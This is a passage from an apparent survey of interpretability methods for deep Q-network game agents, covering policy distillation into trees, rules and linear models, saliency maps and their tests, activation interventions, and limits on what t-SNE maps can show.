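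The RoadRunner tree plays decently, but it is a poor explanation of the DQN because anyone using it to predict the DQN's next action would be wrong in nearly half of all states.

A student can also reach high fidelity without learning anything about the game. *ReShap* (2026), which reports agreement separately from reward for three training methods, including DQN, leaves out one result for each of these two games because the recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions. A student that always presses the same button would match such a teacher perfectly. The Freeway agent that Koul and colleagues studied always moves up, so a tree with a single leaf would have a fidelity of 100%. More generally, if a teacher chooses one action 90% of the time, a student that always chooses that action can reach 90% fidelity. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the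 fidelity of the best constant choice, just as the clusters of a SAMDP needed a better comparison than random clusters.

Two policies can earn the same score on a task and still behave visibly differently. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, distilled a pole-balancing network into a decision tree with at most seven questions on any path. Both kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps every time. But the network applies smoothly varying forces, while each leaf of the tree stands for one fixed force, so the tree switches rapidly between directions and the pole rocks between two angles. On a real machine, this would cause wear that the score does not measure. A DQN chooses from a fixed list of actions, so this difference would not arise, but the score would not show other differences of this kind.

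### Students that are rules or weighted sums

Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022), in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, distilled DQNs into fuzzy rules, which are readable, as decision trees are. Each rule has the form "if the angle is about this and the speed is about that, then the actions have these values". A bell-shaped curve gives each input a membership between 0 and 1, which measures how well it fits the rule's condition, and multiplying the memberships gives the rule's strength. The output is an average of the rules' values weighted by strength, so if two rules apply with strengths 0.6 and 0.2, the first counts for 75% and the second for 25%.

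Two rules were enough to come close to the DQN in cart-pole and in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A lunar landing task needed no more than six. The same rule systems failed when Gevaert and colleagues trained them directly by reinforcement learning, even with two or three times as many rules. This fits Rusu and colleagues' findings with small networks. A simple model can often represent a policy that it could not have learned directly by reinforcement learning. However, every decision blends all the rules, so the rule that applies most strongly does not always determine the action.

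Linear students are simpler still, computing a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, and the weights serve as the explanation. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) train them on a fixed set of recorded games, which helps when the teacher is no longer available to query. Their loss combines plain imitation with the teacher's advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the teacher's average behaviour. In a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, many of which have the same effect, this loss gave linear copies of a DQN better and steadier scores than imitation alone. In MountainCar, imitation alone was enough.

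They also distilled an agent that trades a financial asset (built from trees, not a DQN). The linear student learned one sensible rule, which is to buy when the volume of bids exceeds the volume of offers and sell when the reverse is true. Yet an importance measure applied to the original agent had rated most of its inputs as highly important. Dispoto and colleagues think the measure missed the pattern that the rule captures. That may be right, but a linear student computes a weighted sum, which cannot express a feature that matters only in combination with others, so the student would drop such a feature even if the original agent relied on it. The rule is profitable in a market without transaction costs, but this is evidence about the market as much as about the agent.

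### Tree size and the meaning of the inputs

Testing whether people can follow such models requires studies with people, which are expensive, so researchers often count some property of the model instead. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two measures that need no human subjects. They rewrite every student as a plain Python program with all the calculations written out one after another. They use the time the program takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

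The two measures can disagree. A balanced tree with 127 questions uses only seven of them for any one decision, but someone who wants to know everything it might do has to read all 127. A neural network uses nearly all its weights for every decision. On simple control tasks such as cart-pole, trees were more readable than networks when measured by the work needed for one decision. When measured by the size of the whole model, a compact network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Rewriting the programs was essential, because without it small and large models of the same type got almost the same values.

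Kohler and colleagues support their measures by noting that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier than formulas. This check is rather weak because neither measure considers what the inputs mean. One of the trees that Qian and Zhao extracted tests whether "Feature 12" is at most 14,173.283. The feature is one of 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and Qian and Zhao list its lack of meaning as a limitation. Such a tree is short and quick to run, but a reader can't relate it to anything in the game.

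Good inputs can also make the copy more accurate. With the drones' 14 raw observations, Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched the networks in only 78.2% of states. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in range, raised this to 97.9%. Al-Tamari and Kadour likewise gave their tree a combination of the pole's angle and speed that engineers already use in controllers. The finished trees use concepts familiar to engineers because people supplied those concepts as inputs. Even if such a tree predicts the network well, this doesn't show that the network computes the same concepts, for the same reason that a probe's success doesn't.

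The more faithful a tree is, the larger it tends to be. Farooq and Iqbal allowed different depths, the depth being the largest number of questions on any path:

| Depth | Fidelity | Internal nodes per drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | not reported |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

Farooq and Iqbal intend the full tree, with its 1,800 questions, to be checked by a program rather than read by a person. A human auditor gets a part of the tree with 8 to 15 nodes, which contains the paths to the leaves where collisions are likely.

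Another response is to prune the tree after building it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from a method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which turns a network into a tree-shaped program that a person can edit. Their best procedure counts how often the agent passes through each node, removes a batch of the least-used nodes, and runs the agent in the game again. If the reward has dropped too far, it restores the nodes and tries removing half the batch. Checking the reward avoids a weakness of the SAMDP, which deletes rare transitions whether or not they matter.

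| Task | Type of teacher | Teacher's reward | Tree's reward before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | DQN | −101 | −102 |
| CartPole | other | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | other | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | other | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees could have up to 1,024 leaves. Pruning cut the CartPole tree to eight and then six leaves without loss. On a lunar lander with continuous controls, the average reward fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then rose to 206 with 32, but rewards varied so much between games that this rise may be due to chance.

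Pruning can make the tree a worse explanation of the network without lowering the reward. The program accepts a cut if the tree still plays well, even if it no longer plays like the network. After many cuts, the tree may show how to balance a pole but reveal little about how the network does it. Ringer and Tokic also acknowledge that the number of leaves is an untested proxy for how well people understand a tree.

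### Using the student in place of the network

Replacing the network with a readable student that plays as well would answer most of these objections. The student's fidelity to the network would no longer matter, and the proof that the repaired toy Pong tree never loses would apply directly to the policy in use. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, argue along these lines that explanations of a network can't capture its full complexity and may mislead, so high-stakes uses call for a model that people can understand completely.

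If that is the goal, imitation may not be the best way to get there. Vos and Verwer optimise small trees directly for reward. Their program works with a quantity $x_{s,a}$, which measures how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. It maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,\bar r(s,a)$$

where $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Some constraints make the visits consistent with the rules of the problem, and others only allow actions that a single tree of the chosen size would take. Given enough time, the solver can prove that no better tree of that size exists.

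They compared this with VIPER on 13 small problems, using trees with at most seven questions and giving VIPER a perfect teacher. After two hours, the direct method did at least as well on 11 of them. The biggest difference was on a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where the agent slips at random and has to avoid holes. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree 0.68. The perfect teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the lake. VIPER's tree used some of its few questions to copy the teacher's moves there, though the tree's own simpler route never goes there, and it had too few left to avoid the holes on the left. In 8 of the 13 problems, seven questions were enough to come close to the best possible policy.

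But the method requires a complete description of the problem, and the largest problem in the comparison, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, has only 2,424 states. VIPER did better on it, scoring 0.80 to the method's 0.43. For Atari games, imitation is still the practical option. Kohler and colleagues used DQNs as teachers and gave their students the positions of the objects on the screen instead of pixels. Some fairly small students could solve Pong, which needs 20 input numbers. None solved Seaquest, which needs 180, although the target was only 2,000 points and the trees could have up to 128 nodes. Replacing the network with one of these students would also require deploying the program that finds the objects on the screen. If that program is a neural network, its mistakes need explaining too.

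## Intervention experiments: testing what saliency maps and activations show

A tree distilled from a DQN usually takes object positions as its input, so it can't show which parts of the screen the network responds to. Saliency maps are supposed to show this by colouring each pixel according to how much it matters to the network's output. To find out whether the agent responds to an enemy, someone has to move the enemy and see what changes, even when a bright patch over the enemy looks like proof.

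### A derivative for every pixel

Jacobian saliency is the size of the derivative of the network's value estimate, $V$, with respect to each pixel, $x_i$:

$$S_i=\left|\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

In a DQN, $V$ is the highest Q-value. If the derivative of $V$ with respect to a pixel is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.001 raises $V$ by about 0.0005. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower $V$.

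One could nudge each of the 28,224 input numbers in turn and rerun the network every time. A backward pass gives all the derivatives at once. The program first runs the network forwards and stores what each unit computed. It then starts at the output with a derivative of 1 and works back towards the screen, multiplying by the slope of each step on the way. Take a network with two pixels and one hidden unit:

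$$h=\max(0,\,3x_1-x_2),\qquad V=2h$$

When both pixels are 1, $h=2$ and $V=4$. The derivative of $V$ with respect to $h$ is 2, and the derivatives of $h$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and −1. The derivatives of $V$ with respect to the pixels are therefore 6 and −2, and the map shows their absolute values, 6 and 2. If $3x_1-x_2$ were negative, the hidden unit would be inactive and both pixel derivatives would be 0.

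Training uses the same backward pass to find the derivatives for the weights, so saliency needs hardly any extra code. Greydanus (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, published a notebook that computes it in a few lines. The code squares the derivatives, multiplies them by a brightness factor set by hand (15 for the value map and 1 for the map of the agent's actions), and lays them over the screen. Brightness therefore can't be compared directly between the two maps.

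### Racing cars, divers and score digits

A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how much better one action is than another, and the difference between actions can be tiny. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) measured both for a Seaquest network trained with a variant of deep Q-learning. The average state value was about 15, while the gap between the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04. A saliency map of a Q-value may therefore show mostly what makes the situation good or bad, and very little about why the agent preferred one move to another.

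Wang and colleagues designed a network that computes the two parts in separate streams and then adds them:

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\left(A(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'}A(s,a')\right)$$

$A(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Subtracting the average advantage prevents the network from shifting an arbitrary amount between the streams. The design was mainly meant to speed up learning, but it also made it possible to draw separate Jacobian maps for the value and for the advantage of the best action.

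They did this for Enduro, a racing game. The value map was bright along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score. The advantage map was almost blank when the road ahead was clear and lit up when a car was directly in front. This makes sense, since steering hardly matters on an empty road. However, the published evidence is two moments from one game that the researchers picked.

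Zahavy and colleagues drew Jacobian maps for an ordinary DQN and used them to support two claims they could not settle with their t-SNE maps. One claim concerned the divers in Seaquest. They showed three states with a diver in view. In one, the diver is bright and the agent is shooting at it, which they took to mean that the network had mistaken the diver for an enemy. In another, both the diver and an enemy are bright, and in the third, the diver is dark.

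A derivative measures how strongly the estimate responds to the diver's pixels, but it doesn't show what the network takes the diver to be. The agent might fire at anything on its row, or fire constantly. A better test would be to replace the diver with an enemy, then with empty water, and compare the Q-values for firing in all three cases. If the values were similar for the diver and the enemy and much lower for the water, the claim that the network treats the diver as an enemy would be well supported.

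The other claim concerned the score display. Agents tended to stall on Breakout's second screen, which differs from the first only in the score shown. Zahavy and colleagues found that the score digits were bright in the saliency maps for several games and suggested that the network had come to depend on them. The maps show that the value estimate is sensitive to those pixels, but not that this sensitivity makes the agent stall. They proposed training an agent that cannot see the score, which would have been a proper test, but left it for future work.

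### How a derivative can mislead

Suppose a network's value estimate depends on two inputs as follows:

$$V=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ can represent two escape routes from a ghost, each of which is enough to keep the agent safe. When both routes are open, at $(1,1)$, the inputs sum to 2, but $V$ is capped at 1. A tiny change to either input leaves the sum far above the cap, so both derivatives are zero and the saliency map is dark, even though closing both routes lowers $V$ from 1 to 0.

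A DQN could easily compute such a function, because $\min(1,z)=1-\max(0,1-z)$ and its hidden units apply $\max(0,\cdot)$. Replacing the derivative with a larger change does not necessarily help. Closing one route leaves the output at $\min(1,1)=1$, so a method that removes one thing at a time would also give both routes zero importance.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, raise the separate objection that derivatives treat every pixel as free to change independently, whereas pixels in a game change together. When a ball moves, one small block of pixels goes dark and a neighbouring block lights up. The screens that Breakout can produce are a minute fraction of all possible images. Changing the pixels along the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest, tends to produce an image outside that fraction, perhaps one with a faint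 speckle over the whole screen. A correct derivative can therefore describe a change that will never happen in the game. Training included no such images, so nothing controlled how the network responds to them.

### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues preferred a visible change. They blurred one small region of the screen and measured how far the output moved. This is perturbation saliency. For the current frame $I_t$ and a location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

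$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot\left(1-M(i,j)\right)+A(I_t,\sigma_A)\odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t,\sigma_A)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, with a blur width $\sigma_A$ of 3, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. $M(i,j)$ is a mask that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades along a bell curve with a width of 5 pixels. Where the mask is 0.5, a pixel with brightness 0.8 and blurred brightness 0.2 becomes 0.5. The blur is meant to make an object's position uncertain without adding anything new to the picture. A grey square would also hide the ball, but its edges might look like an object.

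Their agents were not DQNs. They were actor-critic agents, whose networks output a probability for each action (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). The networks also had a memory and received one frame at a time instead of a stack of four. The saliency of a location for the actor and for the critic is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\left\lVert\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\rVert^2,\qquad S_V(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\left(V(I_{1:t})-V(I'_{1:t})\right)^2$$

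$I_{1:t}$ is all the frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred. $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. If blurring changes the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the saliency is $\frac12(0.25+0+0.25)=0.25$. Repeating the blur at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 runs of the network for an 80-by-80 frame.

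The maps were much cleaner than Jacobian maps, and Greydanus and colleagues used them to reinterpret some familiar behaviour. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball was approaching, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was using a memorised series of moves that works against this particular opponent.

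They may well be right, especially since Danesh and colleagues later found Pong agents that could win without using their observations. But the dark ball is weak evidence for their explanation. The method blurs only the latest frame, and the network's memory may still hold the ball's position from earlier, unblurred frames, so the blur could have almost no effect even on an agent that tracked the ball closely. Changing the opponent or the ball's path would distinguish the two explanations.

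A similar experiment on the agents' memory had the same problem. Shrinking the memory vector by 1% affected the Pong and Breakout agents most just before the ball reached the paddle, but Greydanus and colleagues admit that the agents might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Shortcuts planted in advance

Nobody knows the right answer for most of these readings, so Greydanus and colleagues created a case where it was known. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. For one set of agents, these pixels encoded the move that a strong expert agent considered most probable. These agents learned to imitate the expert and could succeed by reading the hints alone. For a control group, the pixels had random values, so those agents had to learn from the game itself.

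After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The blur maps separated them clearly in all three games, with the hint pixels bright for the agents that relied on them. (The researchers also used these agents in a survey of students.)

This is much better evidence than a plausible reading of a single frame, because the maps passed a test they could have failed. But the test was close to the easiest possible case, since the hints sat in a fixed place away from the game and fully revealed the answer, and the researchers knew where to look. A shortcut that a DQN finds on its own is likely to involve things that also matter for legitimate play, such as the ball's position at a particular moment in a rally. The map would then highlight the ball whether the agent was tracking it or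 using it as a cue to start a memorised routine.

### Tying a map to one action

The blur formula adds up the changes in all the action scores. Suppose blurring a region raises the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 2 and 1. The saliency is 1.5, six times as high as in the earlier example, but the probabilities and the preferred action do not change. With a DQN, the Q-values would replace the action scores, and a uniform shift in them is only a change in how good the situation looks. Given the Seaquest figures of 15 and 0.04, such shifts may well dominate the map.

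Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, developed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to deal with this. Their main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps two black pieces with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays next, so the older methods mark the queen as important for the bishop move.

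SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax from policy distillation at a temperature of 1. If $P(s,\hat a)$ is the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ in state $s$, its loss when the state changes to $s'$ is

$$\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

A change that affects every action equally cancels out here. SARFA then takes the remaining actions by themselves and measures how much their shares have changed relative to one another, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$. If they have changed a lot, Puri and colleagues regard the region as less relevant to the chosen action. The final score combines the two quantities in a harmonic mean:

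$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and the agent takes the first. Covering different regions of the screen might have these effects:

| Effect of covering the region | New Q-values | Blur formula | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action loses 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action loses 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
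| Only one alternative gains 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

SARFA handles the uniform loss correctly, whereas the blur formula gives it the highest score of the three. The last row is less convincing. $K$ is supposed to discount changes like this one, which leave the chosen action's value exactly the same, but $K$ is 0.90 here and barely lowers the score, which would be 0.27 without it.

Puri and colleagues found that using both quantities worked better than using either alone. They tested this on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move, and SARFA matched the players' choices better than the older methods. That is useful for someone learning chess from the program, but it doesn't establish that SARFA finds the pieces the program relied on, since the program could reach the right move in a way no human player would.

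### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Together, these 11 papers made 46 claims.

| Claims | Jacobian maps | Perturbation maps | Object maps | Attention maps | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About what the agent focuses on | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
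| Also explain behaviour | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Tested in some further way | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Object maps come from masking one whole object at a time, and attention maps come from networks with a built-in mechanism for weighting parts of the screen. The list includes the claims about Enduro, the Seaquest diver and the score digits, none of which had been tested. Atrey and colleagues single out the diver claim as one that nobody could refute, because it is unclear what would count as evidence against a "misunderstanding". That seems a little harsh, because swapping the diver for an enemy would be a reasonable test, but Zahavy and colleagues did not propose one.

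Testing a claim about an agent can take little effort. In one case, researchers suspected a Pacman agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet right beside it. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as before.

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues ask researchers to state which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour follows. They then change the state of the game rather than the image, because blurring a ball produces a picture that Breakout could never display, while moving the wall of bricks produces a valid screen. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can set every object's position. They tested actor-critic agents without memory, built on the same convolutional design as the 2015 DQN, and computed Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps for each.

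The saliency map of a Breakout agent was bright around a partly dug tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be bright too. Atrey and her co-authors tested this by shifting the bricks sideways or mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle. The brightness did not follow the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right, and mirroring the scene did not mirror the map. The brightness evidently depended partly on the tunnel's position.

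This result undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agent has a general concept of tunnels. The agent could still be aiming at them, because the experiment measured saliency in the altered scenes and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that has only ever dug in one place might aim there deliberately but be unable to use a tunnel anywhere else.

Amidar is a maze game in which the agent has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own figure, possibly because the agent used the score to track its place on a memorised route. To test this, the experimenters changed only the displayed score, in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times, for 1,000 steps per run.

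All four changes altered the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the score over time hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the maps would not have known which agents were in trouble. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations is statistically significant, but three are significant in their appendix. The discrepancy does not affect their main point, because with 1,000 time steps even a very weak correlation can be significant.

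The result can also be read as partly supporting the maps. They highlighted the score, which suggested that the display mattered to the agent, and altering the display did hurt its play. The maps could not show how the agent used the score. The result gives some support to Zahavy and colleagues' suspicion about Breakout, though it comes from another game and another kind of agent.

**Enemies in Amidar.** Object saliency was only weakly and inconsistently correlated with an enemy's distance from the agent, although enemies seemed to become brighter on the maps as they approached. Across 1,000 recorded frames, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the experimenters moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.06 to 0.04.

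In the blur maps from the recording, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only one of the five showed a significant effect, and it was small (−0.13). Something else that tends to occur when enemies are near probably caused most of the pattern, and further observation without intervention would not have revealed this.

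Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" and not an explanatory one. A map can suggest hypotheses, but experiments are still needed to test them.

Saliency maps can still suggest useful hypotheses. Greydanus and colleagues noticed from the maps that their poorly performing Pacman agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts. This led them to check the reward, and they found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The maps only prompted this check, which anyone can repeat without them.

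### A benchmark on four DQNs

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that experiments like those in Amidar don't show whether a saliency map is wrong or has been misinterpreted. They therefore measured the maps without relying on human interpretation. They also used real DQNs, trained on Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and took 1,000 states from each game.

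They compared five methods: the blur maps, SARFA, occlusion, RISE and LIME. Occlusion covers one small square at a time with a plain colour. RISE covers random parts of the screen many times and averages the results. LIME covers combinations of larger patches and fits a simple linear model to the outcomes.

The "sanity check" replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A saliency map that depends on what the network has learned should change drastically. For comparison, pairs of random maps had an average similarity below 0.04 on all three measures. Most methods passed. The blur maps changed much less than the others when the output layer became random, which is worrying because that layer turns the 512 activations into Q-values.

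The formula for the blur score may explain why. If blurring a region changes the activations by $\Delta h$ and the output weights are $W$, the score is $\frac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. With random weights, this is on average proportional to $\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$, so the map shows where blurring changes the activations, largely regardless of how the network uses them. When Huber and colleagues measured only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, the map depended far more on the learned weights. Covering the region with black instead of blurring it made little difference, so the problem was the scoring rather than the blur.

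The other test starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with those that the map rates highest. If the map is right, the network's output should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues recorded the chosen action's Q-value, to test whether the map explains the value of the situation, and its lead over the average action, to test whether the map explains the choice. They also covered the screen in two ways, with black and with random noise. These are the average areas for Pacman, where higher is better:

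| Method | Value, black cover | Choice, black cover | Value, noise cover | Choice, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| Blur maps | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
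| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method scores well in every column. Occlusion with black is excellent when the test also uses black, but worse than a random map when the test uses noise. Switching the occlusion colour to grey reverses this. Scores also vary widely between states, and the first score, 3.08, has a standard deviation of 3.2. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps explain the choice better than every method in the original comparison when the test uses noise.

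Like the maps it evaluates, the test relies on unrealistic screens. A screen that is 90% black is no more realistic than one with a smudged ball, and Huber and colleagues report that their networks sometimes gave a fully covered screen a higher value than the original. They also tried 4,918 combinations of settings and selected the ones that did well on this same test, within a time limit. The scores therefore probably overstate the methods' performance somewhat, which makes the failures stronger evidence against them.

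The most useful finding for anyone reading a DQN's maps is the difference between what affects the network's value estimate and what affects its choice of move. In Pacman, the other methods frequently highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers examined did. The score helps in judging how the game is going but not in deciding which way to turn. If the same applies to Breakout, the score digits that Zahavy and his co-authors found highlighted may have influenced the network's value estimate without much effect on its moves.

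Huber and colleagues argue that no saliency method can be used to answer the general question of what mattered for a decision, but that each can be used to answer a narrower one. For example, in Pacman, where the background is black, SARFA with black circles shows which objects' presence affected the choice of move. They advise researchers to choose the question first, and warn against adjusting the settings until the map looks reasonable.

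### Changing the activations

All these experiments change the network's input. They can establish that the agent responds to a diver, but not that it does so through the pattern of activity that an analyst has labelled "diver on board". Looking at activations can't establish this either. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, explains that a probe can read off information perfectly even if the network never uses it. To test whether the network uses it, the experimenter has to change the internal activity while leaving the input alone, and check that the output changes in the predicted way.

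The immediate effect of changing activations in the last hidden layer of a DQN is easy to calculate. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, so adding a vector $d$ to them changes the Q-value of action $a$ by $w_a\cdot d$, where $w_a$ is the list of weights for that action. Suppose $d$ is the direction a probe associates with having a diver on board in Seaquest, and adding it raises the Q-value of "up" by 0.08 and that of "fire" by 0.03. If "fire" was ahead by 0.04, the agent now goes up. The experimenter can't predict from this calculation how the agent will behave over the next hundred steps. Because a DQN has no memory, the experimenter would also have to add $d$ again at every step to maintain the intervention.

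Thomas Bush and colleagues ran this type of experiment over whole games in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, which isn't a DQN, plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. It has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and it updates this memory three times before every move.

Probes predicted two things from the agent's activations for a single square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Both predictions concern the future, so a probe that gets them right is decoding something like a plan. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

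To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. On its squares they added the probe's vector for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction leading into it:

$$g'=g+w_k$$

Here $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for the square and $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for answer $k$. Adding $w_k$ to $g$ raises the probe's score for that answer by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$, so the probe's output for the square is bound to change. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will change its route, so an intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control interventions added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

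| What the vectors were meant to redirect | Layer | Trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| The path of a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| The path of a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Meaningless control vectors sent the agent the long way in about 30% of the levels in five of the six rows, so a success rate of 56% is less impressive than it looks. Rates above 90% show that the agent uses what the probe found, and in the way its label predicts. No map or probe alone could have shown this. The levels were artificial, though, because the researchers made 25 designs of each type by hand and rotated and mirrored them to get 200.

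Interventions on activations can also mislead, because adding a vector may produce a pattern of activity that never occurs in normal play. The same objection applies to gradients and blurred screens. *The Weight of Silence* warns that an effect seen with only one type of intervention may be a side effect of that intervention. Bush and his co-authors varied the strength of the vectors and the squares they changed, and also tried steering the agent towards the solution in levels it normally fails.

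Activation patching reduces the problem by copying in activations that the network has produced itself. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* ran a language model on one tic-tac-toe board and replaced its activations with those from another board, to see whether it would then play the move that suited the other board. The replacement activations determined the move when inserted late in the network, but had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21. When the activations came from an unrelated board chosen at random, the model played that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases, so the act of replacing activations does not by itself explain the result.

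The experimenters also tried to steer the model by pushing its activations along the direction that separates boards where X moves next from boards where O does. Whose turn it was could be read perfectly from the middle layers, but pushing the activations there was not enough to control the model's moves.

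## Mathematical results on what these explanations can guarantee

Unlike an experiment on one network, a theorem covers everything that meets its assumptions. A trained DQN often doesn't meet them, so a theorem's assumptions matter as much as its conclusion.

### When the islands on a t-SNE map are real

The earliest theorems about t-SNE showed that it draws round clusters as separate clusters if they lie far enough apart in the data. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, point out that these proofs assume unusual settings. The proofs cover the early phase of the calculation, in which the program exaggerates the attraction between similar points, and they require an exaggeration factor that grows in proportion to the number of points. For 120,000 game states, that factor would be far larger than the standard value of 12.

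Someone looking at a DQN map also needs the converse, that islands on the map imply clusters in the activations. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* shows that this is false. The proof rests on what happens when one adds the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between points:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

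Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$. The constant multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it cancels. The similarities therefore stay the same for every width $\sigma_i$, the perplexity search gives the same width, and t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps.

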